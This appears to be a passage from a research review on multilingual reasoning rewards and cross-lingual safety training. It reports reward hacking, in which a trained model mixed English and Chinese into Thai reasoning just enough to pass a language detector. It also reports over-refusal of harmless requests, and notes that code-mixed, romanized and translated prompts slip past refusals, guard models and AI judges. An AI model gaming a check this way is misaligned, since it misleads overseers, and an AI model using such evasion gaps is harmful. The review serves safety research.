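Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond English-Centric Training*, argue that mixing is useful. They trained Qwen2.5 3B with GRPO on problems in one language and tested it on mathematics questions in six. In some versions they added an instruction to use a particular language, and in some of these they also gave half the total reward for consistency. The last two columns show how often the reasoning was in the language of the question.

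| Training language and changes | Average accuracy (%) | Consistent on Chinese questions (%) | Consistent on German questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 55.7 | 89.0 | 96.2 |
| Chinese | 61.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Chinese, with instruction | 53.7 | 99.6 | 97.3 |
| German | 61.4 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| German, with instruction | 60.5 | 52.4 | 0.0 |
| German, with instruction and reward | 52.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 |

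Enforcing consistency lowered accuracy by 7.6 points for the model trained on Chinese and by 9.4 points for the one trained on German. The drop from 61.4% to 60.5% is weak evidence of how much reasoning in German lowers accuracy, because the instruction did not make the model reason in German.

Huang and colleagues conclude that a model can use stronger ways of reasoning when it is free to change language. They also suggest that German's grammar may explain why training on German worked better than training on English. A simpler explanation is that the German-trained model reasoned in English whatever the language of the question. On English questions, the two models were almost equally accurate (62.8% and 62.7%). The German-trained model's advantage came entirely from the other languages, where the English-trained model mostly reasoned in the language of the question.

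The published example of "mixed" reasoning fits this explanation. Asked a German question about a cake sale, the model reasons in English but keeps a few German nouns, such as "Kekse" (biscuits), and correctly calculates a profit of $78. The version with the consistency reward reasons in German, makes an arithmetic mistake and gets $76. The experiment is therefore better evidence that this model reasons well in English than that it benefits from mixing.

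In *GRPO Beyond English*, a study from Apple, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) compared English with other languages more directly. They trained nine models with up to 8 billion parameters, using 11 training languages. In some runs, a correct answer earned a bonus if the model reasoned in English, and in others if it reasoned in the language of the prompt. Wrong answers earned no language bonus, so a model couldn't raise its reward by writing poor reasoning in the right language.

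Rewarding English reasoning gave an average advantage of only 1.3 to 4.1 points, depending on the model. The advantage was larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French, Chinese, Japanese or German. These averages cover languages that the models had trained on. Huang and colleagues tested a model on six languages after training it on one, which may partly explain why they found a larger drop in performance.

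The averages also leave out some difficult cases. Dobler and colleagues rewarded reasoning in the prompt's language only if the model already used that language in at least 2.5% of its reasoning. Most of the Qwen3 models that had already gone through further training met this condition only for Chinese. The researchers ran each experiment only once, so small differences between individual models could be due to chance.

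Some models did much worse than the average suggests. When Gemma 3 4B trained on Bengali problems with a reward for Bengali reasoning, its accuracy on easy mathematics fell well below its starting level, whereas it improved with a reward for English reasoning. Gemma 3 1B showed the same pattern in Swahili. Requiring a model to reason in the user's language often reduces accuracy only slightly, but a developer would need to check each model and language.

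Reasoning that leads to an accurate answer can still be hard to read. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2026) argue in *AdaMame* that visible reasoning in an unfamiliar language makes a model's answers harder for users to understand and trust. Readability also depends on the reader. A safety auditor who reads English may prefer all reasoning to be in English, but a Ukrainian student checking a solution may be unable to use English reasoning. Both could find a mixture of three languages hard to read.

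### Passing the language check without keeping to the language

A language consistency reward can be hacked because it relies on a program to identify the text's language. M-Thinker's reward combines such a check with a second reward for correct answers. To help carry the model's English ability over to other languages, an AI judge compares the model's reasoning on a problem with the model's reasoning on the English version, and awards up to one extra point if the intermediate results match.

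M-Thinker, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, kept to the language of the question in over 99% of its responses in the five training languages, as measured by its own detector. Its accuracy after two rounds of training was 42.7%, compared with 50.0% for a model that was rewarded only for correct answers and answered in English.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, trained their own versions of M-Thinker and found a problem with the language check. One published response answers a Thai question about which odd numbers below 2010 have reciprocals with terminating decimals. The final answer, 202, is correct. The reasoning starts in Thai but soon mixes in English and Chinese words, often within the same sentence. The detector still classified the whole response as Thai with a probability above 99.9999%.

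The researchers think the model drew on English and Chinese reasoning to match the English solution, and included enough Thai to pass the detector's check. They saw much less of this in another model that had a similar detector but no AI judge. But that model only lost a bonus of 0.1 for using the wrong language, while M-Thinker's reward fell to −1. The heavier penalty may also have given M-Thinker a stronger incentive to pass the check, so the comparison doesn't show that the judge was responsible.

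Ki and colleagues also found mixing when they tested the original M-Thinker models. They used a stricter measure of language consistency that checks both lines and individual words. On the five training languages, the untrained model scored 51.9%, while two trained versions scored 0.3% and 0.1%. The researchers attribute these low scores to heavy mixing in the trained models' reasoning.

The combined score is close to zero whenever either check fails almost every time, so these near-zero scores don't mean that the reasoning contained almost no French or Thai. The direction of the change is more informative. Training raised consistency in these languages from 6% to over 99% by M-Thinker's own detector, but lowered it by the stricter measure. The size of this contrast is uncertain because the two groups used different mathematics tests and their measures also gave different results for the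 untrained model.

### Checking each step and raising the standard gradually

The method that Wang and colleagues propose, Progressive Code-Switching (PCS), checks the reasoning line by line. It treats each line as a step, removes the mathematics and runs the language detector on what remains. The score is:

**step-level consistency = steps in the target language / all steps that contain words**

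Suppose a solution has 20 lines, four of which contain only formulas. If 12 of the other 16 are in Thai, the score is 12/16, or 75%. English lines now lower the score even when most of the text is Thai.

Before reinforcement learning, the researchers translate 30% of the lines in English solutions and fine-tune the model on the results to teach it to alternate between languages. During reinforcement learning, a correct answer receives a reward of 1, or 1.1 if its step-level consistency meets a threshold. A well-formed wrong answer receives 0.1 in any language.

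The required level starts at 10%. Every 40 training steps, the researchers check what share of the correct, well-formed responses reach it. If at least 90% do, they raise the level by 10 percentage points, up to a maximum of 95%. Under GRPO, the model learns little from the bonus once nearly every correct answer gets it, so raising the level makes the bonus informative again.

To test whether the gradual increase mattered, the researchers replaced it with a bonus that grew directly with the share of target-language steps. The model switched languages faster, but its accuracy was lower throughout training. They attribute the lower accuracy to the model switching before it had learned to reason well in the new language.

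They also compared the finished models under stricter and looser definitions of consistency. The table gives the percentage of responses to a mathematics test that were correct and had the required share of steps in the target language. The bonus-only model got an extra 0.1 if a detector classified the whole response as being in the right language.

| Model | At least 80% of steps | At least 90% | At least 95% |
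|---|---|---|---|
| M-Thinker (reproduced) | 38.2 | 34.0 | 22.9 |
| PCS | 37.9 | 37.1 | 34.3 |
| Bonus only | 31.6 | 30.2 | 27.2 |

At the 80% threshold, a response can pass with one in five steps in another language, and M-Thinker scores slightly higher than PCS. At 95%, M-Thinker loses two fifths of the responses that passed at 80%, while PCS loses about a tenth. The two were almost equally accurate when language was ignored, so the gap comes mainly from the language of their reasoning.

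PCS also lost little accuracy. Averaged over the five languages, it was between zero and 2.3 points less accurate than a model rewarded only for correct answers, depending on the test and model size. The drop in accuracy was similar in Apple's study.

The comparison favours PCS, because the researchers measured consistency in much the same way as they had rewarded it. A model could also exploit a line-by-line check by packing a lot of English into one long line. PCS tended to write longer lines than the other models, so the researchers examined the longest line in each response. The detector classified at least 96.7% of these lines as being in the target language, and a separate AI model found mixing in fewer than 2%.

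The second result is more convincing because the first relies on the same detector that misjudged M-Thinker's Thai. Neither covers the shorter lines, where a few English or Chinese words could still go unnoticed. There is no sign that PCS learned to exploit its check, but the tests don't rule it out.

Ki and colleagues also phase in their language reward, multiplying the reward for a correct answer in the question's language by 1.2 at the start of training and by 3 at the end. Most of the improvement in consistency came earlier, though, from fine-tuning on reasoning written in five languages. For Qwen3 4B, fine-tuning raised the strict consistency score from 23.4% to 88.6%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 89.6% without a language reward and 89.9% with one.

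So rewarding only correct answers doesn't always cause a drift to English. But this training lasted only about 100 batches, and the switch in the Ukrainian run described earlier began at around step 100, so a longer run might have drifted too.

### Which cases meet the definition?

*DeepSeek-R1* uses the term "reward hacking" for a case where the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests. It discusses language mixing separately, as a readability problem.

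That distinction is reasonable if the developer wants only correct answers. The reward then matches the developer's goal, so a model that reasons in English or a mixture of languages and scores higher by giving more correct answers has really improved.

The case is less clear if the developer wants readable reasoning but rewards only correctness. In the Ukrainian run, the researchers wanted the model to reason in Ukrainian, but it stopped using Ukrainian almost entirely while its accuracy rose by 17 points. If Ukrainian was a firm requirement, training raised the reward while making the result worse, which is reward hacking by the definition in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. If it was only a preference, the gain in accuracy may have outweighed the loss of Ukrainian. The developer has to decide which it was, because the training results can't show it.

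M-Thinker's Thai response is the clearest case of hacking. The reward explicitly required Thai, and the detector passed the response even though any reader could see that it wasn't consistently in Thai. The final answer was correct, but the model still earned credit for consistency it didn't have. The evidence that training encouraged this behaviour is strong but indirect. Training raised the original M-Thinker models' detector scores to nearly 100% while lowering their consistency on a stricter measure, but none of these experiments changed only the detector and measured whether the mixing disappeared.

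## How can safe behaviour be trained to hold across languages?

The simplest approach is to train a model to refuse in English and rely on the result carrying over to other languages. This doesn't always work, even though models seem to use a shared refusal mechanism across many languages. *AI Safety Lost in Translation* (Wu and Brandao, 2026) compared English-only safety fine-tuning with fine-tuning in English and Italian on small open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families. English-only training sometimes brought no improvement in Italian, and it made some models worse. Bilingual fine-tuning wasn't a reliable fix either, since it repeatedly did worse than other methods. Safety instructions in the prompt generally helped.

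Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, ran a larger test in twelve European languages. They started from versions of Llama 3.1 whose refusals other developers had deliberately removed, so most of the safety they measured came from their own training. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model. In every pair, the preferred answer was a refusal and the rejected one was harmful.

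The table gives attack success rates as percentages. The lower-resource group is Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, which all have far more text available than Zulu or Yoruba.

| Training data | Pairs | 8B, higher-resource | 8B, lower-resource | 70B, higher-resource | 70B, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama, refusals intact | – | 2.0 | 18.5 | 1.6 | 4.4 |
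| Refusals removed, no new training | – | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Six higher-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

English-only training carried over well to other languages in the 8B model but poorly in the 70B model, which still answered 19.8% of harmful requests in Slovenian. In the researchers' figures, training on all twelve languages gave the lowest rates of answering harmful requests only for the 70B model, though they write that it did so for both. In the lower-resource languages, the 8B model trained this way had the highest rate of the four versions compared.

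The twelve-language set also had twelve times as many pairs as the English one, so some of the 70B model's improvement may come from the extra data. But training on 17,334 pairs in the higher-resource languages still left a rate of 5.2% in the other languages, which suggests the choice of languages mattered too.

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on this test. The researchers found that multilingual training doesn't have to lower scores on a general knowledge test, but that kind of test wouldn't show whether a model had started to refuse harmless questions about medicines or locks.

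### Pairing harmful requests with harmless ones

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, built training data that includes harmless counterparts to harmful prompts. Well-aligned models often refuse to translate harmful prompts, so their method removes the harmful words from an English prompt, translates the remaining template, and fills the gaps in the new language. For example, a template that asks where to buy an item is harmful or harmless depending on the item. Some versions use local groups, events or institutions instead of English ones.

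The researchers expanded 2,000 English prompts into 44 languages in this way. They fine-tuned models on refusals, helpful answers to the harmless versions, and general instructions, then applied DPO to pairs of each fine-tuned model's own answers. The table gives percentages for three models. The first two result columns are averages over test prompts in up to 60 languages, and the last two are scores on tests of general knowledge (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8K).

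| Model and stage | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Knowledge | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B, before | 10.3 | 10.3 | 61.6 | 63.3 |
| After fine-tuning | 3.0 | 13.4 | 60.1 | 50.3 |
| After DPO | 1.4 | 6.3 | 61.7 | 51.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B, before | 21.5 | 2.7 | 67.1 | 83.0 |
| After fine-tuning | 4.3 | 28.4 | 60.6 | 75.6 |
| After DPO | 2.9 | 19.8 | 62.3 | 76.2 |
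| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 15.9 | 4.5 | 72.0 | 84.0 |
| After fine-tuning | 1.7 | 14.1 | 65.2 | 67.9 |
| After DPO | 2.0 | 5.3 | 63.6 | 68.5 |

Fine-tuning made all three models much safer but also made them refuse more harmless requests. DPO undid most or all of that increase for Apertus and Llama, but Olmo still refused seven times as many as before. All three models also lost 7 to 16 points in mathematics, which the researchers think may be due to the quality of their general instruction data.

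The refusal figures for harmless requests are probably too high, because safety experts fluent in the languages agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels in a sample they checked. But Llama's result was less favourable on OR-Bench, a separate test of needless refusals, where its refusals rose from 4.6% to 24.8%. Part of that rise may be an improvement, since the researchers judged about a fifth of the OR-Bench prompts to be harmful.

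The safety gains are also less certain because the same template method produced both the training and the test prompts. On PolygloToxicityPrompts, an outside test of toxic output, Olmo's score improved from 7.0 to 5.7, but Llama's worsened from 4.4 to 6.1 and Apertus's from 4.7 to 5.8. Encouragingly, languages absent from the training data improved almost as much as those in it.

Safety training may reduce a model's usefulness mainly for people who don't use English. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared models with and without safety training on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, in English and five other languages. An AI judge picked the more useful response, and in most of the other languages it chose the model without safety training more often than it did in English. In many of those languages, safety training also gave less protection than in English.

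### Training on mixed and transliterated text

*Code Mixologist* (2026), a guide to building models for mixed text, recommends adding code-mixed attacks to safety training. The closest test of that advice is *BanglaShield*, which trained a guard model rather than a chat model. The guard is a small classifier fine-tuned to sort prompts into four levels of harm. *BanglaShield* trained a separate version on each of the three written forms of the same Bangla prompts, and another on all three together. The scores are macro-F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms at each level and reaches 100 for a perfect classifier.

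| Tested on | Trained on Bangla script | Trained on code-mixed | Trained on Latin letters | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangla script | 87.2 | 81.2 | 44.7 | 87.8 |
| Code-mixed | 76.3 | 85.9 | 34.6 | 88.3 |
| Latin letters | 39.4 | 42.9 | 80.2 | 84.4 |

Training on mixed text instead of Bangla script raised the score on mixed text by about 10 points and lowered it on Bangla script by 6. It hardly helped with romanized Bangla. Only the version trained on all three forms did well on all of them. It had three times as many training examples, but these were the same prompts written in different forms, so the improvement probably came from the variety of forms. The mixed prompts kept the Bangla words in Bangla script, so the test doesn't cover the mixture of English and romanized Bangla that many people type.

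Chat models may learn to handle mixed-language requests more safely without training on mixed-language examples. Training on each language separately with a method called MPO (multilingual reward gap optimization) reduced the success of mixed-language attacks.

### Copying English's preference for safe answers

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, start from how strongly a model prefers a safe answer to an unsafe one. They call this the reward gap, although no reward model is involved. It is the difference between the two answers' average log-probabilities per token:

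**gap = log P(safe answer) / its length − log P(unsafe answer) / its length**

In Llama 3.1 8B, the gap averaged 1.58 in English, so a typical token of the safe answer was about 4.9 times (e^1.58) as probable as one of the unsafe answer. In Swahili, the gap averaged 0.05, which made it only about 1.05 times as probable. Languages with smaller gaps generally had higher attack success rates.

MPO trains the model to bring each language's gap close to the English gap for the same request:

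**loss = (β × gap in the other language − gap in English)²**

The constant β scales the other language's gap. When β is 1, gaps of 0.05 and 1.58 give a loss of 2.34, and equal gaps give a loss of zero. The English gap is computed from the model before training, so the target stays fixed. A second loss term penalizes changes to the model's activations on English prompts.

The researchers machine-translated 100 English pairs into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili, making 700 pairs with the originals. The table shows how often MultiJail attacks on Llama succeeded. The average covers English and five of the other languages, and the last column covers Yoo and colleagues' mixed-language requests.

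| Training | English | Bengali | Swahili | Average | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6 | 49.5 | 37.8 | 31.9 | 18.1 |
| DPO on the same pairs | 6.4 | 22.9 | 37.1 | 14.7 | 5.7 |
| MPO | 2.2 | 12.4 | 10.8 | 6.0 | 1.6 |
| MPO, copying the Arabic gap | 7.0 | 17.8 | 46.4 | 17.0 | – |
| MPO, copying the Bengali gap | 35.6 | 63.5 | 84.4 | 58.2 | – |

MPO did better than DPO in every column, with by far the largest margin in Swahili. Its improvement on mixed requests is notable because the training data contained no such requests, though it is weak evidence about everyday Hinglish. In Gemma 2 9B, which was safer to begin with, MPO lowered the average from 11.0% to 6.8%.

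The last two rows show that the result depends heavily on which language the model copies. Copying Bengali, where the model barely preferred safe answers, made it less safe in every language, including English. The researchers say that copying Arabic brought no meaningful improvement, but the average fell by almost half and only Swahili got worse.

Replacing the English gaps with a constant also worked less well. Setting the target for every request to 1.58, the average English gap, improved safety only a little. Higher constants made the model safer but much less useful. The way the gap varies from request to request therefore seems to contain information that a constant loses.

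Scores on knowledge, mathematics and conversation stayed about the same or rose slightly after MPO. These tests consist of ordinary questions, so they don't show whether the model began to refuse harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. The attack test also counted an attack as failed only if the model gave a meaningful refusal, so some of the improvement in Swahili may come from clear refusals replacing irrelevant replies.

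### Using English preferences to judge other languages

MPO needs a safe and an unsafe answer in each language. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, avoid the need for prepared answers by having the model judge its own. They start with a Llama 3 8B model that has had preference training in English, and keep a copy from before that training. If the trained model finds an answer much more probable than the earlier copy does, then the answer probably has qualities that the training favoured:

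**reward = β × log [P_trained(answer) / P_earlier(answer)] − α × length**

The last term stops the method from favouring long answers. The procedure has three steps:

1. The model writes ten answers to each prompt in Spanish, Russian, German, French and English.
2. The formula scores each answer as a response to the English version of the prompt, with an added instruction to reply in the other language.
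3. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair for DPO. The whole process then repeats with the improved model.

The English prompt matters because the model learned its preferences from English prompts. The resulting scores agreed with GPT-4o's choice between two answers 65% of the time, averaged over the four other languages. Agreement fell to 56% when the prompt was in the original language, and to 47%, slightly worse than guessing, when the researchers translated the answers into English first. An ordinary reward model agreed 62% of the time, so the advantage over existing tools is small.

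Two rounds of training raised the model's average win rate on a test of general helpfulness by 12.7 points, or 6.0 points after a correction for answer length. The main tests measured helpfulness, not refusals. If the model prefers needless refusals in English, the method would also copy that preference into other languages, because it uses the model's English preferences as its only standard of quality.

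*CroCo* takes a similar approach with a separate reward model trained on English preference data. The policy generates 64 answers to each prompt in each language, and the reward model ranks them. When both answers in a pair are in the same language, the reward model only needs to rank them correctly, because any bonus it gives that language cancels out. DPO on these pairs never lowered scores on a set of language tasks by more than 1.3 points, while ordinary fine-tuning on translated instructions lowered them by up to 11.3. These results again concern ability, not safety.

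### A reward model for 72 languages

A developer who wants one threshold for all languages needs more than correct rankings. In *MR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) trained a family of reward models on 100,000 examples in 72 languages. Given a task, an answer and written criteria, the models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. They can compare two answers, score a single answer, or decide whether it is right.

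To produce training data for the reward model, a larger model judged each example three times: with instructions and reasoning in English, with only the instructions in the other language, and with both in the other language. The researchers kept an example only if all three verdicts were correct. This filter gives the reward model consistent examples, but it also removes the cases where a change of language led to a wrong verdict.

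The mR3 paper reports that its reward models outperform much larger models on multilingual benchmarks. These benchmarks measure accuracy, mainly in choosing the better of two answers. They don't test whether the same answer gets the same score in English and Hindi, a test that other accurate reward models have failed. mR3 can score single answers, so this would be straightforward to test. It also worked best with English instructions and reasoning, so translating the scoring criteria might change its verdicts.

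### Rewarding agreement between languages

Another approach rewards a model directly for giving the same answer in every language. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026), in *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, did this for mathematics, without using any correct answers. The model translates 1,000 English problems into the other languages itself and solves each version 32 times. In the main version of the method, the reward for a final answer y is:

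**reward = log q(y)**

q(y) is the share of attempts across all languages that end in the answer y. If 60% of attempts end in 18, each of them gets log 0.6 = −0.51. An attempt whose answer appears in only 5% of attempts gets log 0.05 = −3.00.

Training with GRPO on this reward raised average accuracy from 33.1% to 40.9% in the smallest Qwen2.5 model, from 44.2% to 59.3% in the 7B model, and from 55.2% to 76.9% in the 14B model. In the 7B model, however, accuracy in Swahili fell from 19.8% to 17.6%.

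Agreement is a useful signal in mathematics because wrong answers tend to differ from each other, while correct ones are the same. A model that receives a harmful request can only refuse or comply, so the wrong choice can easily be the majority. Suppose a model answers one harmful request ten times in each of three languages:

| Language | Refusals | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| English | 9 | 1 |
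| Hindi | 3 | 7 |
| Swahili | 1 | 9 |
| All three | 13 | 17 |

If the reward is based on all 30 responses, a refusal gets log(13/30) = −0.84 and a harmful answer gets log(17/30) = −0.57. Within the English group, GRPO then gives the single harmful answer an advantage of +3.0 and each refusal −0.33, so training for agreement would make the model less safe in English.

Elhady and colleagues also describe a version that compares every language with English alone. In the example, refusals would then get log 0.9 = −0.11 and harmful answers log 0.1 = −2.30, so training would spread the refusals to the other languages. But if the model refused a harmless request nine times out of ten in English, training would spread that mistake too.

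A consistency objective needs another source of information about which requests to refuse, because a model that complies with everything or refuses everything is also perfectly consistent across languages. Real models can come close to either extreme. Copying the Bengali gap made Llama less safe in every language. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B answered only 0.4% of Neuwinger and colleagues' translated harmful requests, but it also refused 32% of the harmless counterparts. *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a consistency loss that developers add to existing safety training. That training can supply the information about which requests to refuse.

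### Changing only part of the model

Full fine-tuning changes the whole model and can damage its abilities, so some researchers change only the parts that matter most for safety. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) summarizes one such method, Soteria, which looks for the attention heads most responsible for harmful output in each language and adjusts only those. An attention head is a component that controls how the model uses other tokens when it processes a given token. Changing about 3% of the model's parameters improved safety in all ten languages tested, including English, Chinese, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, while scores on general tests stayed about the same. The original paper, *Soteria* (2025), also describes a version that adjusts heads important in most of the languages, so that one change can work for all of them.

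*Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) updates only the pathways that a model uses to refuse in several languages. It reports a lower average attack success rate than the methods it was compared with. If languages do share these pathways, this could help with languages that have little safety data. It would help less with a language in which the model doesn't recognize harm.

Banerjee and colleagues also describe a correction for code-mixed prompts, where words such as "violence" lose influence over the model's output. The correction detects this loss and restores the words' influence, which recovers about 80% of the safety lost to mixing. In the same line of work, attacks succeeded about 9% of the time in English and about 69% of the time in mixed text. If the correction removed 80% of that 60-point rise, the success rate would fall to about 21%, still more than twice the English rate.

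It is also possible to leave the parameters alone and change the activations while the model runs. Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier on activations from ten high-resource languages and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language. When the classifier labels a prompt harmful, the method strengthens the harm direction, and when it labels a prompt harmless, the method removes that direction. They measured the result as:

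**selectivity = harmful requests refused (%) − harmless requests refused (%)**

Averaged over three models and six low-resource languages, this method achieved a selectivity of 54.5. Without any intervention, the models refused 43.9% of harmful requests and 9.8% of harmless ones, a selectivity of 34.1. Of two existing steering methods, CAST brought no overall improvement, scoring 33.6, and AdaSteer scored only 6.8 because it refused so many harmless requests.

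### Guard models and translation

A guard model can improve safety without any change to the chat model. *BanglaShield* tested three existing guards on its Bangla prompts. The table gives the percentage of unsafe prompts that each guard and the paper's own classifier passed as safe.

| Guard model | Bangla script | Code-mixed | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3 | 60.1 | 51.8 |
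| PolyGuard | 32.7 | 35.2 | 60.4 |
| IndicGuard | 30.3 | 32.3 | 62.9 |
| BanglaShield | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Mixing in words from another language raised the miss rates only slightly. Writing in Latin letters nearly doubled them for PolyGuard and more than doubled them for IndicGuard, even though both were built for several languages.

Even an imperfect guard can help, because the chat model refuses some of the requests that get through. Six chat models complied with 36.6% of the more serious harmful requests in mixed text, and with 16.6% when IndicGuard screened the prompts. When each chat model instead classified the prompt itself before answering, the rate fell only to 30.5%. But the better guards also blocked up to 63% of prompts that were offensive but didn't ask for harmful help. The researchers thought a model should answer these.

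The BanglaShield classifier's near-zero miss rates may not carry over to real use. Of the 698 safe prompts in the test, 576 were customer complaints that the researchers made from product reviews using templates, and the training data contained complaints made the same way. The classifier could pass most of the safe prompts just by recognizing a complaint. The test has few harmless questions about drugs, weapons or self-harm, which are the most likely to cause false alarms.

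Developers can also translate a prompt into English before screening it. According to the review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), this works better than multilingual classifiers for most low-resource languages. But translation can lose the harmful meaning, as *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) points out. If a translation turned hot-wiring a car into warming one, as in the Bengali version of MultiJail, the English prompt would contain nothing to block.

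Translating code-mixed prompts into English can help safety filters catch unsafe ones. Rastogi and colleagues ran two filters on code-mixed prompts written by people, then ran them again after translating the parts that weren't in English. One filter flagged 2.13% of the prompts as unsafe only after translation, and the other flagged a larger share. These are shares of all the prompts, so the filters could have missed a higher share of the unsafe ones.

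Zhou, Resck and colleagues found that language identifiers can misclassify mixed text as English, so a system that translates only when it detects another language could still fail on such text. Translating every prompt would avoid this error but add cost and delay.

### Losing safety through later fine-tuning

Companies and researchers often fine-tune an open model after its developer has finished safety training, for instance to improve its Bengali. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* describes work by Upadhayay and Behzadan in which fine-tuning on harmless data in new languages weakened a model's safety.

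Training meant to improve safety can weaken it in some languages. Zhao, Hu and colleagues compared MPO with nine other methods on the same 700 pairs of safe and unsafe answers. One of them, CPO, raised Llama's average attack success rate on MultiJail from 31.9% to 44.2%. The rate rose from 14.6% to 22.9% in English and from 37.8% to 67.0% in Swahili, but fell from 52.4% to 29.2% in Korean. On AdvBench, the same training lowered the average from 20.9% to 9.3%. A developer who checked only Korean, or only AdvBench, would have concluded that the model had become safer.

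## How should consistency across languages be tested?

Most safety research still tests models only in English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers published from 2020 to 2024 at conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, all with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract. The researchers excluded the 28% that turned out not to be about safety. English-only papers outnumbered all the others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Chinese came second, with about a tenth as much research as English. About half of the English-only papers didn't specify the language studied, so readers could easily assume the results apply to every language.

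Developers' own reports had a similar gap. Of 24 highly ranked models with a published report, 20 supported many languages, but only five reports described multilingual safety training and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave).

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* reviews research up to 2026. It covers 50 studies selected from about 1,500 records, with Claude Sonnet doing part of the screening. It finds that researchers still build most test sets by translation, and it lists only three benchmarks for African languages. This review and the earlier one searched for different things, so comparing them can't show whether the gap has narrowed since 2024.

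The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) examines which African languages future safety benchmarks should include, based on how much training text each language has, whether major AI systems support it, and how well models perform in it. If languages are added in order of readiness, those with the least training text will come last, even though models' refusals have often failed most in such languages.

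### What the institutes' joint tests showed about grading

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by AI safety institutes and government offices from eight countries and the European Union. They tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The English set had 699 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts in total, and native speakers checked them. For some languages, they used only part of the set.

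An AI judge and human annotators decided whether each response was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant. The published rates use the human verdict where they disagreed. On average, 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable, and every language came within about 10 to 15 points of English. The gaps were larger for jailbreaks. Japan's institute reports that they succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. These results come from a single run per language, and the institutes treat them as indicative.

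The exercise is more informative about grading. The AI judge disagreed with people on 18.9% of Japanese responses, 15.0% of Telugu ones and 10.6% of Mandarin ones, but on no more than 5% in four of the ten languages. In the most common type of disagreement, the judge accepted a response that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content.

These headline figures probably include disagreements about whether a response was a refusal. The French figure is 8.3%, for example, even though the French annotators agreed with the judge about acceptability 97% of the time. The headline figures also don't show the direction of the errors. Japan's institute published fuller counts for 400 responses from each model.

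| Number of responses | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to people | 81 | 30 |
| Unacceptable according to the AI judge | 41 | 11 |
| Refusals according to people | 152 | 224 |
| Refusals according to the AI judge | 67 | 150 |

For Model 1, the judge and the annotators agreed on acceptability in 90% of cases. But the judge missed 40 of the 81 unacceptable responses, so relying on the judge alone would have given a failure rate of 10% instead of 20%. It never rejected a response that the annotators accepted. A high agreement rate can therefore hide a large error in the failure rate, because most responses are acceptable and easy to agree on.

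Human grading had problems too. Annotators could see the judge's verdicts, which may have influenced their grades. Korean reviewers often disagreed about borderline responses and sometimes changed their minds on a second reading.

The institutes changed some of this in their next exercise, which tested AI agents in nine languages. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used two AI judges and kept their verdicts off the annotators' main sheet. One judge disagreed with the annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Agent tasks are harder to grade than chat replies, but some of the increase may have come from annotators no longer seeing the judges' verdicts beside their own.

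According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), the lead institutes carried out the main tests, and several others ran tests of their own. Kenya graded the Kiswahili responses and wrote new fraud tasks, but ran no models. An institute that doesn't run the models can check the grades but can't easily check how the responses were produced.

### A design that separates the explanations

A good test changes only the language or form of a request. The table lists the main elements of such a test, the mistake each helps to avoid, and a study that has used it.

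| Element | Mistake it helps to avoid | Used in |
|---|---|---|
| A harmless counterpart for every harmful request | Calling a model safe because it refuses everything | *Minionese* |
| Native speakers check the prompts | Blaming the model for a mistranslation | First joint exercise |
| Natural text as well as translated and machine-mixed text | Blaming language for the effect of odd wording | *Script Gap* (harmless messages only) |
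| Repeated samples of each response | Relying on one lucky refusal | Item response study |
| Separate counts for each kind of response | Counting confusion as safety or as harm | *SpeechJBB* |
| Annotators don't see the AI judge's verdict | Copying the judge's errors into the human labels | Agent exercise |

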